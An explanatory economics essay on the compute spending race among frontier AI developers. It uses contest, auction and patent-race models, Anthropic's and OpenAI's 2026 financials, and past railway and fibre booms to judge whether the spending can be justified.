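| User | Estimated share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20% to 30% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the hyperscalers' own services | Up to about 5% |
| The frontier AI labs inside Google and Meta | About 15% |
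| Everything else | Probably more than half |

OpenAI alone had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025 roughly half of Meta's ran recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts to show users. The rest of the world's supply goes to smaller language model developers, people running open-weight models, and uses such as image generation, biology and robotics.

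The race may explain half or more of the spending, because some of the hyperscalers' best customers are themselves in it. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Musk's SpaceXAI. In Amazon's accounts this looks like ordinary customer demand, but Anthropic uses much of the compute to stay at the frontier. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving existing customers.

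The frontier developers' share of new capacity is also larger than their share of the existing stock. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start a year with 20 of every 100 units of the world's AI compute and quadruple them, while the world's total triples. They then have 80 of 300 units, or 27% of the stock, but they added 60 of the 200 new units, or 30%. Their share of new capacity rises every year that they outgrow everyone else.

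However, frontier developers also use computing for purposes other than the race, such as answering questions from the hundreds of millions of people who use OpenAI's and Google's products. Some fear of falling behind is also unrelated to reaching superintelligence first. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors worry that AI is taking business from search. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, the largest one-day drop in its history. A company in that position may build data centres to protect its existing product.

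The race explains Meta's spending better than that of the other three big spenders, because Meta has no cloud business on their scale to fall back on. Its new AI model, Muse, uses so much compute that Meta expects to make money on it only after becoming more than ten times as efficient, which it hopes to do within a year. When Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." The company's operating margin had fallen from 40% to 20%, though an $18 billion legal settlement probably caused more of the fall than data centres did.

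Competition between AI developers could soon account for most data centre construction. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at the pace in the example above, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip and data centre industries. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth from there would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the growth of the whole economy.

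## How much should one company spend to stay ahead?

Even an enormous prize limits what a company should pay to win it. Extra spending on compute is worthwhile only if it passes this test:

added chance of winning × (value of first place − value of second place) > added cost

If first place is worth $1 trillion more than second, spending another $100 billion on data centres is justified only if it raises the company's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. If it raises that chance by only five points, the expected gain is $50 billion.

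Economists call this a marginal test because it applies to the next purchase rather than the whole budget, so a company may be right to spend its first $100 billion but not its second. The total gain is also limited. If a company already has a 30% chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, spending can raise that chance by at most 70 percentage points, which is worth $700 billion.

Nobody can measure these chances precisely, but the test makes clear what someone has to believe in order to spend another $100 billion.

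### Diminishing returns

Progress from scale tends to come with each multiplication of compute, so every further step costs more than the last. Suppose each doubling of a company's spending adds 10 points to its chance of winning, and first place is again worth $1 trillion more than second:

| Spending rises from | Added cost | Added chance of winning | Value of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | $50 billion | 10 points | $100 billion |
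| $100 billion to $200 billion | $100 billion | 10 points | $100 billion |
| $200 billion to $400 billion | $200 billion | 10 points | $100 billion |

The company should double its spending once and should not go as far as $400 billion. The step from $100 billion to $200 billion breaks even as a whole, but its early dollars buy more than its late ones, so the company does best by stopping partway, at about $144 billion. When gains follow this pattern, the best stopping point is:

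best spending = gain per doubling × (value of first place − value of second place) / 0.69

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A prize ten times as large would justify at most ten times the spending, or $1.44 trillion.

The claim that building larger models brings diminishing returns is weaker than the claim that it brings none. Storm (2025) made the stronger claim in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, arguing that building larger models was leading nowhere and that a bubble was about to burst. Capabilities have improved faster since then, so that version of the argument was wrong.

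The chance of winning may also rise less smoothly with spending than the table assumes. When two developers are nearly tied, a small improvement can decide which is ahead, so extra spending is worth most in a close race. If AI takes over AI research, more compute could also bring increasing returns for a time.

### A valuable second place

The test uses the difference in value between first and second place, which can be much smaller than the prize people talk about. Suppose the winner's business is worth $1.5 trillion and the runner-up's $1.2 trillion. The difference is $300 billion, so another $100 billion of spending must add about 33 percentage points to the chance of winning to break even, compared with 10 points if the difference were $1 trillion. If each doubling of spending adds 10 points, the most worth spending falls from $144 billion to $43 billion.

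The value of a lead depends as much on how long it lasts as on how much it earns each month. If first place brought in an extra $5 billion of profit a month, a company would have to hold it for more than 16 years to earn an extra $1 trillion. Even $5 billion is generous, since Anthropic's entire revenue averaged less than $6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. The median time in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been about seven weeks, which would be worth about $8 billion at that rate. A difference of $1 trillion therefore requires a far larger market or a lead that lasts far longer than recent ones.

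### The risk of bankruptcy

A company that borrows or signs long contracts to win can lose second place as well as first. Roughly, the test becomes:

added chance of winning × (value of first place − value of second place) > added cost + added chance of bankruptcy × value of the company if it survives

Suppose spending an extra $100 billion raises a company's chance of winning by 15 points, a gain worth $150 billion. The spending would pass the original test. But if it also raises the chance of bankruptcy by 10 points, and the company would otherwise be worth $800 billion, the added risk costs $80 billion. The total cost is then $180 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the company should not spend the money.

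A bet that loses money overall can still look good to shareholders, because lenders and suppliers bear some of the losses if the company goes bankrupt. Lenders who notice this will charge higher interest or refuse to lend.

### What it would take to have no limit

The limit on spending disappears if the prize is infinite, because any improvement in the odds then justifies any cost. But an infinite prize would also justify any other purchase that might help, such as more researchers or better security, so a company could no longer use the test to decide what to buy. The prize for a company's investors is also finite in practice, because they can't earn more than the economy produces.

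The other possibility is that every loser loses everything, including any money it saved. If the prize is large enough, a company should then spend all it has, provided the spending improves its odds. It can also borrow, but only a limited amount. A lender who is repaid only if the company wins, and who thinks it has a 30% chance, needs a promise of $3.33 for every dollar lent to break even, so to borrow $1 trillion the company would have to promise about $3.3 trillion of its winnings.

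So far, losing the lead has not been ruinous. OpenAI's quarterly revenue fell below Anthropic's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by almost half in the next quarter. Google and Meta have large profitable businesses to fall back on. Ruin is a more realistic danger for a company that sells little besides AI models, but such a company is also the most likely to go bankrupt if it orders too much compute.

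### Dario Amodei's reason for not buying more

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to advance extremely fast but still thinks a company can buy too much compute. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't buy far more if it might soon have what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his answer, he feared that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company.

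Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Anthropic had to choose its 2027 capacity long before it knew its 2027 revenue. Amodei imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. He said "no hedge on earth" could save the company if revenue came to $800 billion instead of $1 trillion.

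His other examples are growth of five times a year instead of ten, and a forecast that is wrong by one year. Worked through, they leave much larger gaps:

| What happens | Annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion a year of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Revenue falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
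| The expected growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei was fairly confident about the technology and guessed that the country of geniuses was one to three years away. He was less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Even a cure for every disease would need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, so the revenue might take one or two years to follow, or conceivably five. An executive can therefore be right about AI and still bankrupt the company by spending too far ahead of revenue, which weakens the argument that fast progress justifies unlimited spending.

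Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses could put them to work on AI research without waiting for customers. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would gain much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there was some gain but said the buyer might go bankrupt first.

Amodei also relied on diminishing returns. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, split evenly between training and inference. Raising the training share from $50 billion to $70 billion gives it 1.4 times as much training compute. If returns are logarithmic, as Amodei assumed, that brings the same progress as going from $5 billion to $7 billion once did, at ten times the cost. He thought the company might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better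 engineers.

Anthropic's later results support Amodei's warning about forecasts, though he has an interest in making the company look prudent and said some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". Third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion annualised, well above the roughly $42 billion that steady tenfold annual growth would have produced by mid-August. But revenue grew by about 47% in that quarter, a pace that would multiply it between four and five times in a year if it continued. That is close to the rate that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had planned for tenfold growth.

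Even so, the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed in November showed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is less than a fifth of the $5 trillion that Amodei rejected, but about six times the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

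### The cost of buying too little

Being cautious about buying compute can also be expensive. When Anthropic ran short of compute, it bought some under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames these purchases for turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss.

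The short-term compute probably did less damage than that suggests. Anthropic's operating profit fell by about $1.5 billion between the two quarters, but it also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, profit was slightly higher than in the second quarter, though the margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. If the expensive compute caused the whole fall in margin, it cost Anthropic about $700 million, which is small compared with a mistaken order worth hundreds of billions.

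But this leaves out the customers Anthropic could not serve well. Second Thoughts described Anthropic's frequent outages in spring 2026 and its botched attempts to save compute, which made its coding product worse. By one estimate at the time, OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic, and the essay suggests that these early deals, which had looked reckless, might now give OpenAI an important advantage. The shortage hurt Anthropic but was not decisive, since Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue during those months.

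### How long can a developer carry the losses?

OpenAI has spent more relative to its income than Anthropic has. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. In the second and third quarters of 2026 it lost about as much again, even on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs. Most of the figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the dollar results for Anthropic are calculated from its margins.

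| | OpenAI, April to June | OpenAI, July to September | Anthropic, April to June | Anthropic, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the quarter before | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.2 billion | about +$2.5 billion |
| Share of revenue | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

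The revenue gap is probably narrower than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. OpenAI's loss is larger than the adjusted figure, which excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites The Wall Street Journal. These figures don't show exactly when OpenAI would run out of money, because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

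OpenAI's future losses depend heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Its adjusted costs rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion in one quarter, or about 24%. If costs kept growing at that rate and revenue kept growing by almost half each quarter, OpenAI would roughly break even in the third quarter of 2027, after losing about another $29 billion. If revenue instead grew by 18% a quarter, as it did in the spring, OpenAI would lose about $87 billion over the same year, including about $31 billion in the last quarter.

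The latest evidence falls between those cases. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue. That was $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), though Axios reported that the earlier figure had counted partners' sales in full. The Wall Street Journal reported that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Annualised revenue of $50 billion implies around $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than in the third quarter. If revenue and costs both grew at about that rate each quarter, the loss would double in roughly nine months.

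A developer can sustain losses like these as long as investors expect growth to resume. A weak quarter is therefore dangerous, because it may make money harder to raise just when the company needs more.

### Does the best model earn more?

Customers seem to pay for quality. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind in real use, and argues that this gap makes a product uncompetitive even at a steep discount. In an informal survey it cites, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding, although Google's models had at times matched the leaders on benchmarks. The survey's audience may have favoured Anthropic, but that is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Several Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Anthropic's Claude.

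Revenue from a good model can also pay for the next one. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a developer spends $1 billion training a model that brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money that year because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. On this account, the losses come from rapid expansion and should end when training budgets stop growing so fast.

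Patel replied that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months, then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. In Amodei's example, if customers left after half the expected time, revenue and running costs would both halve, and the profit would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. If they left after a third of the time, the model would break even.

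Customers have moved quickly between Anthropic and its rivals. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes a constant back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants to see customers choose one and stay. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, so they can move their spending without cancelling anything. A company can therefore lose the revenue from a better model as quickly as it gained it, which lowers the value of being first.

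### Are AI models a commodity?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, expects the AI business to resemble airlines, which have small margins, strong competition and high costs, and depend on equipment that others make. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that the companies are all building more or less the same product with no technical barrier to protect it, which naturally leads to price wars. Their chips also lose value as better ones appear, and a model that needs fewer chips could displace theirs.

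Prices are under some pressure. OpenAI cut prices aggressively to recover its growth. Anthropic said that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Ma reports that Microsoft was considering the Chinese model DeepSeek as a cheaper alternative for one of its own AI agents. Followers can offer cheaper models because the cost of a given capability falls so quickly.

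Still, $600 million is only about 3.5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and greater use more than made up for it. An adjusted margin of 15% is better than airlines usually earn, although it leaves out stock-based pay. OpenAI's results look more like the business Marcus describes, but its losses include heavy spending on future models, so they don't prove that it sells its current ones too cheaply.

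Amodei predicts an industry of three or four companies, like cloud computing, because entering costs so much and requires so much skill. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, even within coding, and expects modest but lasting profits. To explain why competition wouldn't remove them, he mentioned the Cournot equilibrium, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Cournot's model, each company decides how much to produce, knowing that a larger total will lower the price for everyone. With identical companies and a straight-line demand curve, the price is:

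price = (a + n × c) / (n + 1)

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, c is the cost of one more unit and n is the number of companies. If a is $10 and c is $1, one company charges $5.50, three charge $3.25 and ten charge about $1.82. With three companies, each earns $2.25 on every unit it sells, though that may not be enough to pay for research.

The result is much harsher in the model named after Joseph Bertrand. Even two identical companies push the price down to cost if they compete on price and each can serve the whole market, because either can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other.

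Which model fits better depends partly on the supply of compute. In 2026 developers were short of it, and a company with no spare capacity gains little by cutting prices to attract customers it can't serve. If the industry overbuilds, every developer will have idle chips and a reason to undercut the others. Spending to stay ahead could then cause the price war that Marcus expects and reduce the value of winning.

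Amodei acknowledged that the advantage could disappear altogether if AI models could build other AI models, because the ability to make them might then spread throughout the economy. Recursive self-improvement is usually the strongest reason for expecting a lasting lead, but if the methods spread too, the winner could have little to sell that others couldn't make.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

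*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of the theory and evidence by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, identifies three sources of advantage for companies that enter a market first: a lead in technology, early control of scarce resources, and costs that discourage customers from switching. Followers have advantages too, since they can copy the pioneer's work, wait until the market is clearer, and exploit changes that the pioneer is slow to notice.

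The review drew on a study of 48 new products by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, which found that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average. In AI, technology spreads quickly and many customers can leave at short notice, so control of scarce resources is probably the strongest of the three advantages. A developer that reserves chips and power years ahead can leave less for its rivals, but it has to pay for what it reserved even if its forecast is wrong.

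Early statistical studies made pioneering look very profitable. Many used a database in which surviving businesses described their own histories, and these studies put the average pioneer's market share at around 30%. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis suspected that this method left out pioneers that had failed and let successful latecomers call themselves pioneers. For *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), they reconstructed the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories from records written at the time. Chux disposable nappies, for example, had been on sale since the 1930s, though people often credited Pampers with creating the product.

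Golder and Tellis found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that their average market share was only 10%. Companies that led the market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. They rarely failed, and their average share was almost three times that of the pioneers.

These results don't transfer directly to AI. Many of the categories were consumer goods, whose technology changed slowly, and pioneering a product is different from having the best version of it this month. The closest parallel may be Google, which invented key technologies behind today's language models before OpenAI turned them into ChatGPT.

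In a later article, Tellis and Golder (1996) named financial commitment among the causes of lasting leadership, along with persistence and continual innovation. Some eventual leaders had invested for years before their products paid off. This gives a frontier developer reason to spend heavily, but also to keep enough money in reserve to survive a bad forecast and train the next model.

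## What happens when every company reasons this way?

A company that weighs the cost of its next data centre against the value of winning treats its rivals' spending as fixed. When every company does this, much of the spending cancels out, because only one can come first. Economists call this a contest, in which all entrants pay their costs but the prize goes mostly or wholly to the winner.

### A contest for $3 trillion

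In the standard version, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace to the economist Gordon Tullock, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If V is the prize, x the company's own spending and Y the combined spending of its rivals:

expected profit = V × x / (x + Y) − x

The prize here is the difference between coming first and losing. The company should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. If n identical companies all follow this rule:

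total spending = V × (n − 1) / n

expected profit per company = V / n²

For a prize of $3 trillion, the results are:

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion |
| 3 | $667 billion | $2 trillion | $333 billion |
| 5 | $480 billion | $2.4 trillion | $120 billion |
| 10 | $270 billion | $2.7 trillion | $30 billion |

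If all three companies halved their spending, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, and each company's expected profit would double to $667 billion. But if only one company halved its spending, its chance would fall to 20% and its expected profit to $267 billion. Each company is therefore right to spend as much as it does, given what the others spend, even though all three would be better off if they all spent less.

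As more companies enter, each spends less but the total rises. (In a model that adds a shared risk of catastrophe, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each one races harder.)

In this contest, matching a rival's increase in spending is not always the best response. Suppose two of three companies raise their combined spending from $1.33 trillion to $2 trillion. The third does best to cut its own from $667 billion to about $450 billion, because each of its dollars now buys a smaller share of the total. If the other two spent the full $3 trillion, it should spend nothing.

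The waste also depends on how strongly spending decides the winner. In a more general version, outspending a rival two to one multiplies the odds of beating it by 2^r, and total spending is r times the figure above, as long as that doesn't exceed the prize. With three companies and r at 0.5, they spend a total of $1 trillion. With r at 1.5, they spend the whole $3 trillion and expect no profit. If compute decides who leads, then r is high and the industry earns very little from the race. But in spring 2026 Google and xAI both had enormous computing power and trailed OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that r is lower.

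### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and everyone pays their bid. Suppose two companies bid for a prize worth $3 trillion. Neither can settle on a predictable amount, because the other could bid slightly more. In the stable outcome, each chooses its bid at random, with every amount from zero to $3 trillion equally likely. A bid of $1 trillion then wins a third of the time, so it brings in $1 trillion on average and costs $1 trillion. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average.

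On average, the bidders therefore spend as much in total as the prize is worth, for any number of identical bidders. With two, their combined spending exceeds $3 trillion in half of all auctions, although neither ever bids more than the prize is worth.

In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. If the bids have reached 95 cents and $1, the bidder at 95 cents will lose all of it by stopping, but can bid $1.05 and lose only five cents if the other bidder gives up. The other bidder then faces the same choice, so the bids can keep climbing well past a dollar.

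Both bidders are right to ignore money they can't get back. In the same way, a company that has spent $2.9 trillion pursuing a $3 trillion prize, against a rival's $3 trillion, could justify spending another $200 billion to move ahead. The extra spending pays off if the rival then stops, but the rival is making the same calculation. Anthropic is in a similar position with its cloud contracts, since it must pay for much of the computing whether or not it stays ahead.

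But a company that falls behind in AI can recover some of its spending. Its data centres still work, and it can rent them to someone else, as xAI did with one of its own.

### A follower who can't overtake should stop

The companies in Tullock's contest choose their spending once, without watching each other. In real races, companies can see who is ahead and react, which economists first studied in patent races. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a head start is enough to end the competition.

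In their simplest model, two companies look for the same invention at the same monthly cost. The longer a company has worked, the more likely it is to find the invention in the next month. The patent is worth enough to pay for one company's research, but not for the research of two companies that both continue to the end. One company starts slightly earlier and neither can speed up, so the follower always has less experience, though it could still get lucky and find the invention first.

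Even so, the follower should give up at once, however small the gap. Research loses money in expectation until a company has built up enough experience. The leader reaches that point first, and after that nothing the follower does can make it leave. The follower would then have to quit and lose everything it had spent. Both companies can foresee this from the start, so the follower never enters.

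The follower has a reason to compete only if it can become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leapfrogging. It can happen when research comes in stages, because a lucky follower may complete the first stage before the leader does. The former leader may then be the one to quit.

Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible. In another of their models, companies see their rivals' progress only after a delay. In each period, a company can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost. When two companies are level and not too far from the end, both take two steps. A company one step behind may gamble on catching up. A company two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

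Suppose the prize is $100 billion, one step costs $5 billion and taking two steps at once costs $20 billion. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The leader can guarantee itself the prize by taking two steps at once, for a profit of $80 billion, but 40% of the time it takes only one to save money. A follower that takes two steps therefore pays $20 billion for a 40% chance of a tie worth $50 billion, so on average it breaks even. A one-step lead is the difference between a position worth $80 billion and one worth nothing. A larger prize makes companies that are level race for longer, but it doesn't bring a company that is two steps behind back into the race.

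*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reached a similar result in a different model: the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added chance and found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows.

These results pose a problem for the race argument. If a six-month lag were decisive, a follower would gain nothing by building more data centres, and the leader could ease off. In these models, companies spend the most when they are nearly level and none has a decisive lead.

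Meta was spending heavily even when it was far behind the frontier. The logic of the patent race implies that its managers thought they could catch up, and they soon nearly did. A company that is behind contradicts itself if it calls its position ruinous and asks investors for more money, because the request implies that it can still catch up.

Proponents reasonably reply that a lead may not be decisive today but will be once AI takes over AI research, so companies would be racing to be in front at that moment. The staged model supports this, since both companies can have reason to fight for the first stage if finishing it drives the other out. But on this version of the argument, a follower can still recover from a six-month lag now. The company is paying for its position on an unknown future date, so it is hard to say how much to spend this year.

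### Where AI differs from a patent race

The drop-out result depends on several assumptions, most of which don't hold for AI. The most important is that the prize can't support two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have billions of dollars in revenue each quarter, and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model of AI competition in which both firms earn profits throughout, and each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A follower may then keep going because a better second-place AI model earns more than a worse one. So heavy spending by laggards is good evidence that they don't believe a short lag is fatal, but weaker evidence that they expect to win.

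The AI race also has no single finish line. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. But the market was growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than before.

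OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts probably do so more slowly. Frontier models lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks, but took seven months to lose half their share of role-play and lost none in translation. Unlike in a patent race, a follower in most of these markets gets a new chance to win customers every few months.

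In the 1983 models, a company gains experience only from its own work. AI companies that are behind also learn from the leader, so they can catch up without paying for all the research that produced the lead.

AI companies also see less of each other's progress than the simplest race model assumes, because a developer can keep a finished system private for months. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay before rivals see each other's progress approaches zero, the follower always quits. Secrecy therefore helps keep followers in the race, since a company that looks six months behind may have something better in its laboratory. It can also help the leader build a larger lead before anyone responds.

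### Too much investment or too little?

Companies' spending on the race also produces better AI and more of it. The contest formula leaves this out because it treats the prize as fixed, which makes any spending beyond the minimum a waste. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compares what companies invest in a contest for a few dominant positions with what would be best for society. Its model, fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, puts investment at around 1.5 times the level best for society on conservative assumptions, and at around three times that level if lower prices attract fewer extra customers.

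The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If the factor of 1.5 applied to that sum, about $240 billion of it would be excess. The true excess could be very different, because it depends on how valuable AI turns out to be.

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the models themselves. A company that releases a better model takes sales from its rivals, and because society gains nothing from that transfer, it encourages too much investment. The model also gives customers benefits they don't pay for, which leads to too little investment because the company earns nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for every $100 million of benefit customers get free, the company takes $75 million from its rivals, so the release is worth $25 million more to society than to the company.

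The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Zhang and colleagues hold the companies' strategies fixed, while the contest model describes how companies respond to one another's spending. Zhang and colleagues' calculation also covers developing models but not building data centres. Either finding can be checked by asking when customers would have got the same capability without the extra spending. If a rival would have released an equally good model four months later, society gains four months of use from the extra speed, regardless of how much the winner gained by being first.

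### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors have overbuilt before. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873, at the end of an American railway boom, led to the collapse of more than 100 railway companies and a five-year depression. In the 1990s, American telecommunications companies expected internet traffic to grow without pause and raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. When the sector crashed two years later, less than 3% of its fibre-optic lines were in use.

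The AI build-out could take a bigger share of the American economy than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms did. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study for the Brookings Institution (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), projects $10.3 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. The total would pay for 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and for work on another 118 gigawatts due later.

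Most of this has not happened yet. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, put AI-related investment at about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* includes a projection of close to $600 billion for the year, which would be a little under 2% of GDP. The three figures don't count exactly the same things, but the comparison with railways relies on a forecast, and a fall in demand could stop the boom before investment reaches that level.

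AI also does not yet look like fibre in 2002, because demand for computing still exceeds supply. That could change quickly once the capacity now under construction opens, especially because some of the demand comes from developers buying compute to race one another.

If a crash does come, it will leave less behind than a railway or cable crash would. Track and buried cable can serve new owners for decades, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which companies write off over five or six years. Van Nieuwerburgh prices a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. If the equipment loses its value evenly over six years and the rest over 30, about a quarter of the original value remains after six years. If the whole campus lasted 30 years, as a railway might, 80% would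 remain.

The short life of chips would at least help a glut clear sooner than a glut of fibre, which can hold prices down for many years. The grid connections and power plants would last, and so would some of the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the know-how a developer carries from one model into the next loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model's share of revenue.

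### Investors' losses and the public's gains

A loss for investors can be a gain for everyone else. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a one-gigawatt campus is about $41 billion. Suppose its owners overestimated what they could charge, and earn only $20 billion over its life after running costs. Whether society has lost money depends on what the computing was worth to the people who used it:

| | Very useful computing | Less useful computing |
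|---|---|---|
| Value to customers, after running costs | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| Owners' loss | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Customers' gain | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Result for society | $9 billion gain | $11 billion loss |

The owners lose the same amount in both cases, so a crash in AI shares would not by itself show that the construction had been a mistake for the country. Bankruptcy doesn't destroy the campus, and a new owner who buys it cheaply can charge less and still make a profit, as happened with fibre networks that later carried video and cloud services.

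People who build infrastructure often fail to capture its benefits. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives the example of electricity companies. Factories became much more productive when they replaced a central steam engine with many electric motors and rearranged their floors. The utilities sold power at regulated rates, so they could not charge more to the factories that gained most. AI developers have more freedom, since no regulator sets their prices and they can enter their customers' businesses. But competition could limit their earnings as effectively as regulation limited the utilities'.

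A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argues that the American stock market bubble is useful. In its account, private investors would normally put too little into AI because much of the gain goes to other people, and excessive optimism makes up the difference. This is plausible, but nothing ensures that optimism raises investment by the right amount. The argument also supports spending on what the public will use, which may not be what wins a race. For example, a training run that only reproduces a rival's model benefits the public much less than making the rival's model cheaper to use.

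The public can also share the losses, as in the depression of the 1870s, when railway investors were not the only people who suffered. The Bank for International Settlements paper points to the debt behind AI investment and to circular deals, in which companies hold stakes in firms they also trade with. One company's failure could spread to others through these links. Failing companies would have to sell their AI hardware in a hurry, and it is so specialised that they would find few buyers. The losses grow with the amount of debt. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that leases and separate financing companies make the exposures harder to see, even where the hyperscalers' own debts look small.

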